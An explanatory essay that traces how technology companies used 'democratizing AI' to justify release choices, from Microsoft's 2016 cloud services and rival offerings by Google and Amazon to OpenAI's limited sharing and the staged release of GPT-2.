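# How companies' use of "democratizing AI" changed, and which release decisions it was used to justify

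## What companies can mean by democratizing AI

Technology companies use "democratizing AI" to describe plans to spread artificial intelligence beyond the few firms able to build it. They can mean sharing a finished product, the model underneath it, the money the model earns or a say in the rules it follows. Since 2016, companies have used the phrase for all of these, often while explaining how they chose to release a system.

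By "democratizing AI", companies can mean giving more people access to AI, or also giving them a say in decisions about it. In a conference speech, *Microsoft Ignite 2016* (2016), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced a goal of "democratizing AI". Microsoft's *Democratizing AI* describes a plan to build AI into the company's own applications and offer the same abilities to outside developers through its cloud service. The plan gave people outside Microsoft no say in these decisions. In April 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Our principles*, a list of five principles with "Democratization" at the top. That principle calls for giving everyone access to AI, and adds that key decisions about AI must come out of democratic processes and be "not just made by AI labs".

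In the 2016 sense, a company democratizes AI by releasing more of it. Under the second half of OpenAI's principle, a company democratizes AI by giving other people part of its own authority, and those people may well decide that some things should not be released.

### What a company can release

A trained model consists mostly of *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without asking permission, and can train it further to change its behavior. A model has *open weights* when its maker lets the public download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts advised on, explains that this falls short of *open source*, because most downloadable models come without the training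 data or training code, and some come with restrictive conditions. The report's example is Llama, the model family of Facebook's parent company Meta.

An *API* (application programming interface) is a set of rules that one program uses to send requests to another. When a company offers a model through an API, a developer's software sends text to the company's computers and gets an answer back, while the model's weights stay on those computers.

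A *licence* is the legal text that sets who may access, use and share a model, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. Permissive licences place few conditions on users, and restrictive ones forbid certain uses or users. Unlike an API, a licence controls people only through the law. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, pointed out that this control becomes weak after a download, because the model's owner cannot see what users do with it and has to pursue violations itself, which takes time and money.

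Solaiman, then at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, described release as a gradient with six steps. Bengio and colleagues use seven, and the table follows theirs, with a last column for whether the company can withdraw what it gave. (The example in the bottom row is Solaiman's.)

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing they can use directly | Flamingo (Google) | Nothing to withdraw |
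| Hosted access | A chat window, app or website | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| API access | A channel for requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| API access with fine-tuning | The same, plus a way to train the model further on their own examples | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Open weights | The weights, to download and run | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Everything needed to study and rebuild the model, under a licence that limits its uses | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |
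| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | No |

The boundaries between rows are a little unclear. Solaiman counted BLOOM as fully open despite its licence, while Bengio and colleagues place it one step short of fully open because of that licence. Solaiman's six steps also include staged release, in which a developer publishes a system gradually. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. Staging concerns timing, so a staged release can end in almost any row.

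Companies lose much of their control over a model when they move from API access to open weights. While the model runs on the company's computers, the company can cut off a user or fix a flaw for everybody at once. After a download it can do neither. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues note is a real barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy stored elsewhere. Companies can also lose this control unintentionally. Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with hosted access in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

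Solaiman saw a tension between sharing power through openness and limiting harm through closedness. From 2018 to 2022, developers tended to resolve it by releasing language models with fewer than six billion parameters more openly and keeping more powerful ones closed, especially at large companies.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) states in a review of this literature that staged release, hosted access and the other options in the table are all decisions a developer makes about its own interface. The table shows what users will get, but not whether anyone consulted them.

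### Four senses of the word

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) collected AI companies' statements about democratizing AI and distinguished four things the companies might mean by the phrase.

The democratization of *use* means making it easier for many people to operate the technology. People spoke this way about 3D printers in the early 2010s, when the general public became able to buy, build and run them. Microsoft's 2016 plan was mostly about this kind of democratization. Seger and colleagues warn that the risks of wide use sometimes outweigh the benefits. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using an AI tool for discovering drugs, and the same tool can find new toxins. A small licensed group could run the tool, and the medicines could still reach anyone who needed them.

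Stability AI offers the clearest case of democratizing *development*, which means letting more people help design and build AI. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, argued that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese", and that people everywhere therefore need to build the technology for themselves. The company let anyone download and modify Stable Diffusion, subject to terms of use. Other ways to widen development include having volunteers help build a model and offering tools that let people train one without writing code. More than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, over about a year, with coordination from Hugging Face and funding from the French government. Seger's later restatement, *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?* (2024), classifies open-sourcing as one form of model sharing,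 which is one method of democratizing development, which is one of four senses of democratizing AI.

The third sense, democratizing *profits* (*benefits* in Seger's blog version), means widely distributing the value that AI companies capture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in a 2021 talk that it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to "a handful of companies" on the American West Coast. Earlier in the same talk, he had used another sense, making the case for putting AI in the hands of billions of builders. Proposals for sharing profits include taxation, a universal basic income, and a "Windfall Clause", under which a company would commit to donating a meaningful part of any profits that exceeded a substantial fraction of world output, such as 1%.

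Democratizing *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about whether and how AI should be used, built and shared, and by whom. Before the 2026 principles, Altman had written that access to advanced AI, its benefits and its governance should all be "widely and fairly shared", which covers three of the senses. Legislatures and regulators can make these decisions, as can bodies that bring together companies and civil society. A panel of citizens drawn by lot can also hear from experts and then make recommendations. Seger and colleagues want such processes to be legitimate, meaning that people accept a decision as fairly made even when they would have chosen otherwise. They do not expect everyone to agree.

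### Why governance might come first

These senses can conflict, and Stable Diffusion is the standard example. Mostaque defended the open release by saying that Stability AI trusted the community, "as opposed to having a centralised, unelected entity" in control of the technology. Seger, in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, found this ironic because a single unelected company had made the major governance decision to release the system to everyone. The system could make art, but with easy changes it could also make damaging fake pictures of real people.

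Seger and colleagues argue from such cases that the first three senses are all about accessibility, which can do good or harm depending on what becomes accessible. "Democratization", however, implies approval, which they trace to democratic government, where decisions answer to the people they affect. Democratic governments often restrict access, through speed limits, controls on medicines and treaties on nuclear weapons. So a company that calls wide release "democratization" assumes, without checking, that the affected public would have voted for it. If the public would have voted for limits, limits are the democratic choice. Governance therefore takes precedence over the other three senses, which get their moral force from it. Speakers who mean only that everyone can have access should, on this view, say "broad accessibility".

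The precedence argument applies equally to a company that keeps a model closed, because that company has also decided alone. The argument supports consulting the public, not keeping models closed. Consultation is hard because a downloadable model reaches the whole world, and there is no global electorate. Seger and colleagues concede that existing democratic institutions only cover decisions inside democratic countries, and that open calls for public input attract only people who choose to take part. They put more hope in panels drawn by lot, even from the global population. Until such panels have real power over releases, the precedence argument is more useful for showing that a company has misused the word "democratizing" than for deciding what the company should do.

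### Is wide access a kind of popular control?

A reader of *4 ways to think about democratizing AI*, a post about the four senses on the discussion forum LessWrong, commented that nobody talks about the democratization of smartphones, although more people can get one than can get a 3D printer. The reader thought people liked the printers because anyone could draw a design, print it and pass it on. In the reader's view, the masses governed the technology, instead of a small influential group, because each owner decided what to make. The reader heard a similar promise in Seger's first example, Microsoft's plan to put AI into every application. Someone replied that Microsoft already puts telemetry (automatic reporting of usage data) into its products, and asked whether that too meant users would decide what to do with the data.

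Masley's blog essay *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* supports the first reader with some political theory. Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and puts every building to a vote, so a mosque probably never gets built. He argues that democracies worth having protect people's freedom to do things that most of their neighbours dislike, and that a chatbot a quarter of the public enjoys should not vanish because half the public hates it. This is a fair warning against reading the precedence argument as "vote on everything", but it is a weaker objection to the argument itself, because Seger and colleagues count constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic processes.

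How far the 3D-printer argument applies to AI depends partly on whether the user holds the tool. A printer keeps working even if its maker disapproves of what it prints. So does a model whose weights are on the user's own machine, provided the machine can run it, though Solaiman doubted that ordinary consumer hardware could run the large ones. Users don't hold a model they reach through an API or a chat window. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) compares large AI systems to nuclear power, which only powerful organizations can operate, because users lease access and the owner keeps control. The argument is therefore strong for open weights and very weak for Microsoft's 2016 plan.

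It also matters who bears the consequences. Someone who prints a bad coat hook is the main person affected by it, but someone who uses an image generator to fake a photograph of a neighbour harms the neighbour, who had no say in it. In cases like this, wide access gives users control over non-users, which is hard to describe as control by the people. Masley agrees about the extreme cases, and thinks the public should decide collectively whether neighbours may have nuclear weapons, and that it may demand interventions in AI that would be out of place for an ordinary product. So the objection succeeds for tools that people own and that mainly affect their owners. Many AI models fit that description, but the most capable ones, whose release companies argue about most, are the least likely to.

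### How researchers use the word

Academic researchers are no more careful with the word than companies. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. They also searched three leading machine learning (ML) conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. They extracted every sentence containing the letters "democra" from papers published before 24 November 2023, which gave 4,203 excerpts from 1,709 papers, though they elsewhere put the number of papers at 1,537. They used a list of terms to filter out party names and similar noise, then went through the remaining 2,273 excerpts by hand. They kept 916 excerpts, from 506 papers, in which the researchers used the word as part of their own argument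 or evidence.

Two members of the team labelled the first 300 excerpts independently, without fixed categories, then settled their differences and labelled the rest. They sorted the excerpts into four main themes:

- Democratization, meaning any use of "democratize" or "democratization": 213 papers
- Things necessary for democracy or good for it, such as voting: 67 papers
- Dangers to democracy, such as misinformation: 58 papers
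- Mathematical versions of democracy, such as majority voting among several programs: 35 papers

The two labellers agreed almost perfectly on the explicit themes (a Cohen's kappa of 0.973, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give). They agreed much less on which concepts each excerpt linked to democracy, with a kappa of 0.349. Subramonian and colleagues consider that respectable with 110 concepts to choose from, but these labels are less reliable than the themes.

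One member of the team then examined the 213 democratization papers for what was supposed to be democratized, by what means and to what end. The researchers stated no means in 59% of the papers and no goal in 75%. Those who named a means mostly mentioned saving computing power, money or time. The main goals were access and use, particularly by people without expertise. Subramonian and colleagues give no percentage for how often the word simply meant access, but they write that the democratization papers were "overwhelmingly" about access, ease of use and lower costs, while papers with other democracy words discussed debate, deliberation and decision-making. They also read 30 of the democratization papers in full to make sure the excerpts were not misleading, and found none in which the researchers had considered what they were democratizing or planned how to do it.

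The citations show the same pattern. Across the whole sample, 181 papers cited nothing from outside computer science, mathematics and linguistics, and another 88 cited only one work from outside those fields. Of the citations to outside work, 82.3% served as background.

The study has limits. A passing sentence in the introduction to a technical paper is not a policy, and a search for "democra" misses researchers who discuss public participation in other words. The sample also ends in 2023, so it excludes later work on the governance sense, such as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026). That paper draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and aims to reduce unilateral decisions about AI. Still, 213 papers are enough to show that the loose meaning was already normal among the people whom AI companies hire.

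Theories of democracy can support the argument that wider access is democratic. Subramonian and colleagues mention the historian Lewis Mumford, who argued in 1964 that a technology can either distribute power and agency or concentrate them in a few hands. They also mention egalitarian theories, which require that everyone have equal access to the *democratic process*. The papers in the sample rarely make that connection, and usually treat cheaper computing as democratic without explaining why. Like Seger and colleagues, Subramonian and colleagues advise researchers to say "access" or explain the link to democracy.

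### Four questions for each case

Since the word settles so little, it helps to put the same questions to every company that uses it:

1. Who receives what?
2. Who decides?
3. Who can take it back?
4. Which decision did the company cite the word to support?

A free chatbot, for example, lets the public use a model that runs on the company's computers (the second row of the table above). Users do not get the weights or a share of the profits, but the use itself can help them a lot. Seger and colleagues mention people with little schooling or a weak grasp of the language, who can now draft a formal complaint. The company learns how people use and misuse the product, which helps it improve the next version.

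Users decide what to ask, but the company decides nearly everything else, including which model answers, which requests it refuses, who can open an account and how long the service stays free.

A company that hosts a model can also withdraw access at any time, from one person or from everybody. This is the safety argument for hosting, because the company can stop misuse the day it notices it. It is also why the comparison between chatbots and 3D printers fails.

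What "democratizing AI" means depends on the company, and OpenAI's meaning is the easiest to trace. Altman's democratization principle starts with access for everyone, and a free chatbot provides much of that. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with power held by the people, and leaves out a third possibility, a market of many competing providers. If power counts as spread once everyone has access, OpenAI can remain a central provider and still describe itself as decentralizing. It can then use the word to justify keeping the model on its own servers and signing up as many people as possible. The principle also covers who makes the key decisions, and the number of people using the chatbot is not evidence about that.

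## AI tools sold through the cloud

Most of the companies that made "democratizing AI" a slogan in 2016 and 2017 sold cloud computing, renting out processing power, storage and software over the internet. To them, democratizing AI meant offering it as a service that programmers with no training in AI could rent. The customer's software sends a photograph or recording through an API and gets back a label or transcript, and the customer pays by usage. Seger and colleagues would call this the democratization of use, though the companies sometimes made larger claims for it.

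### Microsoft's plan

Nadella (2016) presented Microsoft's version on 26 September 2016, in a keynote to IT professionals in Atlanta. He started with the printing press, which he called perhaps the first machine to democratize access to information. By his count the world had about 30,000 books before the press and 12 million fifty years after it. The web then produced so much more information that people ran short of the time and attention to make sense of it. Nadella wanted AI to do that work, and so to "democratize creation and access to intelligence". (The line about taking AI "from the ivory towers" is not in the speech. Microsoft used it on a web page about the same plan.)

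His plan had four parts. He wanted Microsoft to add AI to its own applications and rent the same components to outside developers. He also wanted Cortana, the company's voice assistant, to manage more of the day for its 133 million monthly users, and Azure, the company's cloud, to supply computing power to anyone building their own AI.

The rented components fit the slogan "democratizing AI" best. Microsoft had just reported a word error rate of 6.3% on a standard speech recognition test, which Nadella called a world record, and he told developers that this technology was "one API call away". They could use it without employing speech researchers. That week, Uber had launched a check that uses Microsoft's image recognition to confirm drivers' identities from selfies. Developers had sent Microsoft's services more than a billion requests since their launch earlier that year.

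The printing press is an awkward comparison because someone who bought a press could print anything, and someone who bought a book kept it. Microsoft's customers were more like a print shop's clients, who get excellent work done cheaply but have to pay again for each new job.

Fortune was blunter about the speech that week. Its reporter noticed that each of the four parts relied on a Microsoft service, and concluded that the plan to democratize AI meant making it easier for people to use Microsoft's own products. That seems right about the motive, but the plan could still work, since a company can widen access to something by selling it. Fortune also observed that every competitor stood to gain in the same way.

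Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI and research group, repeated the commitment on 15 November 2016 in Microsoft's *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence*. He announced a partnership with OpenAI, then a nonprofit research organization, and wrote that OpenAI shared the ambition. The partnership also made OpenAI a major customer. OpenAI had chosen Azure as its primary cloud platform, and it was an early user of machines that Azure would put on general sale in December for heavy work such as training neural networks. As part of the same effort to democratize AI, Shum introduced a service for building chatbots, whose customers would pay only for the computing their bots used.

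Nadella came closest to a claim about power in January 2017, at a technology conference in Munich. According to The Register's *Nadella calls for AI sector to move beyond 'worshipping' a handful of companies*, he asked how the industry could democratize access to AI, "versus worshipping the four, five, six companies that have a lot of AI". His answer was to put AI into every company Microsoft worked with and every interface people used. This would greatly increase the number of companies using AI without changing how many "have a lot of AI", a group that included Microsoft.

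### Google and Amazon

By March 2017 the phrase was common enough for Petersen (2017) to gently mock it in *Google Joins Chorus of Cloud Companies Promising to Democratize AI*. Petersen thought Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, had coined it when he launched the company's Einstein AI apps in 2016. But Fortune's report on Nadella's keynote describes Einstein as not yet launched, so Nadella may have used the phrase first.

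Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom Google Cloud had just hired as its chief AI scientist, spoke in front of a backdrop that read "Democratizing AI". She said the phrase meant "lowering the barriers of entry" and reaching the largest possible community of developers, users and enterprises. In *Welcome Kaggle to Google Cloud*, Li (2017) used almost the same words to explain why Google was buying Kaggle, a website where more than 800,000 data enthusiasts found public datasets and built models.

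Google's main product of this kind came in January 2018. In Google's *Cloud AutoML*, Li and her colleague Jia Li wrote that only "a handful of businesses in the world" had the talent and budgets to make full use of AI. Google already rented out ready-made image recognition, but a general service wouldn't know a clothing retailer's own categories, such as types of neckline. With AutoML Vision, the retailer uploaded its own example pictures by dragging them into a window. Google's software then adapted a model already trained on other pictures (*transfer learning*) and searched automatically for a good network design (*neural architecture search*). Google promised a simple model in minutes and a finished one in as little as a day. The customer then deployed the model directly on Google Cloud, and BigDATAwire (2018) pointed out that the underlying technology was proprietary to Google. Vanian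 (2018) described the launch as part of Google's wider effort to compete with Amazon and Microsoft in selling cloud services.

Amazon had the same idea but took longer to adopt the word. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote in the shareholder letter for 2016 that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, wanted to lower the "costs and barriers" to machine learning for organizations of all sizes. AWS launched SageMaker, a service for building models, in November 2017. In the press release, Amazon (2017) quoted its machine learning chief, Swami Sivasubramanian, who wanted anyone in a "dorm room or garage" to have the technology and cost structure of the largest companies. The only person quoted in the release who spoke of democratizing was a Carnegie Mellon University dean praising a programmable camera. Bezos used the phrase "democratizing AI" for SageMaker in the shareholder letter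 for 2018, where he also reported that AWS as a whole was earning revenue at a rate of $30 billion a year.

SageMaker required more work from customers than Google's drag-and-drop window did. A customer put its data into Amazon's storage and chose one of ten built-in algorithms or brought its own. Amazon then set up the machines, ran the training, tried thousands of combinations of settings and saved the finished model to the customer's storage. The customer could then run the model on Amazon's computers with one click. Andy Jassy, who then ran AWS, told the launch audience that customers could also build a model on SageMaker and run it elsewhere, according to Datanami's *AWS Takes the 'Muck' Out of ML with SageMaker* (2017).

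| Service | What the customer did | Where the trained model ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's speech and image services (2016) | Sent in recordings or pictures and got answers | With Microsoft |
| Amazon Transcribe, Translate, Comprehend and Rekognition Video (2017) | Sent in audio, text or video and got answers | With Amazon |
| Google's Cloud AutoML Vision (2018) | Uploaded example pictures and got a custom model | On Google Cloud |
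| Amazon SageMaker (2017) | Trained its own model on Amazon's machines | In the customer's storage, free to move |

In these examples, customers who needed to know less also held less at the end. Jassy described the same pattern, without calling it a problem, in SiliconANGLE's *How AWS aims to democratize machine learning with cloud services* (2020). Experts wanted fast chips and software frameworks, and ordinary developers wanted SageMaker. A third group preferred to send data to Amazon's models and get predictions back, without building any models. Others only wanted a working call center, and Jassy noted that they were getting the benefit of machine learning "without people necessarily knowing" it was there. So the version of democratized AI that reaches the most people is one whose users may not know they are using AI, and so may have no opinion about it.

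### Does renting spread power?

The companies' statements add up to an argument, although none of them laid it out in full:

1. Few people know how to build AI.
2. A rented service makes that knowledge unnecessary.
3. Many more firms can therefore benefit from AI.
4. Power therefore spreads beyond a few large companies.

Few people disputed that AI experts were scarce. Google's launch post began with the shortage, as did Amazon's, All Things Distributed's *Accelerate Machine Learning with Amazon SageMaker* (2017). But the cloud companies had helped cause the shortage, and to some extent they were renting out the work of people they had hired away from other organizations. Fortune reported in 2016 that Microsoft, Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu were hiring AI researchers furiously, and that many analysts wondered whether they were hoarding them.

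Customers who rent a model don't need to know how to build one, but they still have to judge when it is wrong. Jassy said that people usually rely on automatic translation directly, because mistakes do little harm, but treat the output of facial recognition or forecasting as one input among several. That is sensible, but it takes someone who understands how the service fails, and customers who rent because they have no such person will struggle to do it. Google's launch evidence doesn't help much here. AutoML Vision beat generic image services on two public datasets, which suggests that a custom model is better than a ready-made one, but Google did not report how it compared with a model built by a good engineer.

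The claim that more firms benefit holds up much better. Google counted more than 10,000 businesses using its cloud AI services in January 2018. SageMaker grew from thousands of customers in Bezos's letter for 2018 to tens of thousands in Jassy's account at the end of 2020. Some of these customers would never have hired a machine learning team. The Zoological Society of London, a conservation charity, had millions of pictures from cameras triggered by animals, and staff were labelling the species by hand. It hoped that AutoML would do the labelling and free up money for more cameras. Launch-day testimonials mostly describe hopes (Urban Outfitters was still evaluating the product), but the services probably wouldn't have attracted tens of thousands of customers if they weren't useful.

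Free chatbots are stronger evidence that the 2016 slogan was more than marketing. They also run a company's model on the company's computers, but people can use them without a programmer. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. These totals include people who pay, and they can't be used to rank the two companies because a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one. Both are far larger than Cortana's 133 million.

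Selling AI tools through the cloud also spreads power among the customers to some extent. If a start-up can rent the same speech recognition as a large bank, the bank loses an advantage, and in this sense Sivasubramanian's dorm room claim is true. Li made a similar case in Startup Grind's *The Cloud Will Democratize Artificial Intelligence, says Google's Chief AI Scientist*. She did not want the cloud to be in the hands of "a few elites", and she described a growing pie from which everyone could take more.

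A firm that builds its products on a rented model can come to depend on the cloud company that provides it, much as independent sellers came to depend on Amazon. According to Jeff Bezos's shareholder letter for 2018, those sellers' share of the goods sold on Amazon's site rose from 3% in 1999 to 58% in 2018. They prospered, but they relied on warehousing, payment and delivery tools that Amazon provides.

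UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe as CMA concludes UK cloud market investigation* (2025), which summarizes the findings of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). AWS and Microsoft each received 30–40% of that, or £6.3–8.4 billion together. Google had 5–10%, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*, and fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. The CMA attributed the low rate of switching partly to egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud), incompatible interfaces and a lack of skills.

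Paying by use makes cloud AI tools cheap to start using, which helps small firms. But the provider sets the rate, and a customer who can't easily leave has to accept any increase.

The figures cover cloud services of every kind, in only one country. The CMA's investigators found that AI had not yet changed the market much, though it seemed likely to strengthen the leading companies. The low rate of switching might also mean that customers are content. The companies have since cut the fees. The Stack reports that Microsoft had already abolished them worldwide for customers switching clouds, and that both companies now also offer free transfers in the UK to customers who move a single service elsewhere without leaving the provider. If switching stays below 1% after these cuts, the fees were probably not the main obstacle.

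Terms of service restrict customers more directly. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also sells them through AWS, and its conditions appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Without Anthropic's approval, a customer may not resell the service or use it to build a competing product, including by training a competing model. Most businesses will never want to do either, and Anthropic has an obvious reason not to help a rival. Still, the rule is relevant to Nadella's complaint about "four, five, six companies", because it lets customers use the AI as much as they like but not to become another such company.

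AWS's terms divide the benefits more evenly between Amazon and its customers. In the version on file at ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, customers own whatever they produce with Amazon's AI services. But for some services, including Transcribe, Translate, Comprehend and Rekognition, Amazon may by default store what customers send in and use it to improve those services. Amazon was offering all four to app developers by the end of 2017. Customers of these services may therefore help improve Amazon's models as well as their own businesses. Amazon can also end a customer's use of a service. The terms for QuickSight, a data analysis tool, require customers to warn the people they invite that they will lose access if Amazon terminates the customer's use.

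In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rainer Rehak argues that "democratization" sounds like a political aim but is an economic agenda. He writes that it means "merely broad access to usage for businesses", not that self-organized communities control or help design the technology.

Rehak also anticipates the objection that Google and others give away some of their tools. Google had released TensorFlow, its software library for building models, in 2015, and Microsoft also had a free toolkit. He answers that building a large model takes more than a library. A company must also collect and clean data from around the world, train the model, pay people to correct its answers, and repeat most of this work as the data goes out of date, which only a few organizations can afford. He allows that small, specialized systems might be different, and SageMaker customers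 who trained modest models and moved them out of Amazon's cloud are a fair example.

Rehak is right about the cloud companies' slogan, but he goes too far when he says that control of large systems can "hardly be democratized". Citizens can control a system without owning it or being able to build it. In the UK, for example, Amazon and Microsoft made their latest concessions on cloud fees after a long investigation by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Tech Policy Press reports that the CMA accepted voluntary commitments on fees and compatibility, departing from its own investigation board's recommendation, and opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software. The CMA says in *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition regime* that it can return to formal measures if necessary. This is a small amount of democratic governance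 over AI's infrastructure, and it came from a public authority rather than a cloud company's product.

### What the slogan justified

The cloud companies used "democratizing AI" to justify a fairly consistent set of choices: hosting models as services, charging by use, adding AI to products people already had, and, in Google's case, buying Kaggle. The same reasoning later extended to free chatbots. All of these choices brought AI to more users, and none of the companies used the slogan in these statements to explain why it was withholding something.

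They said very little about safety. Microsoft's web page has one sentence about safety, which calls for design principles that focus on human benefit, transparency and accountability. In Munich, Nadella also asked for "algorithmic accountability" and for AI that people could trust on security and privacy. But neither he nor the page named any test that a service had to pass or any customer that Microsoft would turn away.

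These tools could cause harm. In Amazon's 2017 press release, the police chief of Orlando, Florida, welcomed a pilot of Rekognition Video that would spot "persons-of-interest" in real time. Amazon presented the pilot alongside a football league's statistics project and a hotel website. The pilot did widen the use of AI, since it gave a city police force a tool that the force could hardly have built itself. But the people the system would monitor were not Amazon's customers, and any say they had came through the elected city government.

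In these statements, Amazon and Microsoft justified hosting by its cost and convenience, though they could also have argued for it on safety grounds. OpenAI made the safety argument openly in 2020, when it began selling access to its language model GPT-3 through an API.

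## Access to a model without its weights

OpenAI's launch announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", co-chaired by Altman and Elon Musk, with $1 billion committed by its backers. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. By 2020 it was selling access to a model whose weights it would not release.

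### What "open" meant

The founding statement on OpenAI's website now reads that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) both quoted it as ending "as is possible safely". The absence of "safely" from the current version is a little odd, since the word would have helped OpenAI later. It was the clearest hint in the founding text that safety might one day limit how widely the organization shared its work.

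In an early mission page, from when it had 60 staff, OpenAI subtly changed its goal to ensuring that "AGI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) A company could pursue this goal without sharing the technology itself.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had already distinguished between sharing AI's benefits and sharing its science in a private email. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival laboratory DeepMind, emailed Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI would not solve its safety problem and might increase the danger. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange, which comes from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Hassabis linked to a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?*, about a *hard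 takeoff*, a sudden jump to extremely powerful AI. Sutskever replied that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He argued that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to its goal. The "Open" in the name meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup".

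Sutskever added in parentheses that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) published the email to rebut Musk's lawsuit, but the quotation in the main text of its post ended just before that remark.

The email is good evidence against Musk, who had agreed in writing that OpenAI would share less over time. But it stayed private for eight years, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI had promised the public, who had read an announcement about published research and shared patents.

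OpenAI also stretched the email's meaning. Sutskever's "fruits" sound like what Seger and colleagues call the democratization of benefits. In the 2024 post, OpenAI's main example of benefits was "broad access to today's most powerful AI", including a free version that it said hundreds of millions of people used every day. That is the democratization of use, which a company can offer without releasing its models' weights.

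### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI had to choose between these two kinds of openness in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, most of them weights, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It released a model with about a twelfth as many parameters, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper.

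OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and produce spam and phishing messages. It called the decision to withhold it an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

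In May, OpenAI turned the experiment into a two-part procedure. Staged release left time between model sizes to look for harm, and partnership-based sharing gave selected researchers the larger models early.

| 2019 | Largest public model (parameters) | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Sampling code and a paper |
| May | 355 million | About 250,000 sample texts per model and setting, to help people build detectors |
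| August | 774 million | A template legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A trained detector |

(OpenAI first gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later revised the counts.)

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes what OpenAI watched for between release stages. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues divided possible misusers into three groups: people with few skills, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-funded professional groups, including state-backed ones. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements, and spoke with security experts and defence and intelligence officials. They found people discussing misuse but no sign of anyone writing the code for it. People on the forums showed little understanding of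 the technology. The discussion had faded by the May release, and they thought press coverage had prompted most of it.

This evidence covers the first two groups reasonably well but, as the team acknowledged, covers the third badly because professional groups don't plan operations on public forums. OpenAI left those groups to governments and specialist companies.

The outside partners studied whether GPT-2 could do harm, which is a separate question from whether anyone was trying. Their results were more worrying:

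- In research from Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would.
- The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and got models that could write propaganda for each.
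- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had written in August that a working system would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time.

A detector that is 95% accurate on both machine-written and human text is less useful than it seems. If one article in a hundred is machine-written, then out of 10,000 articles it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six of its flags would be false.

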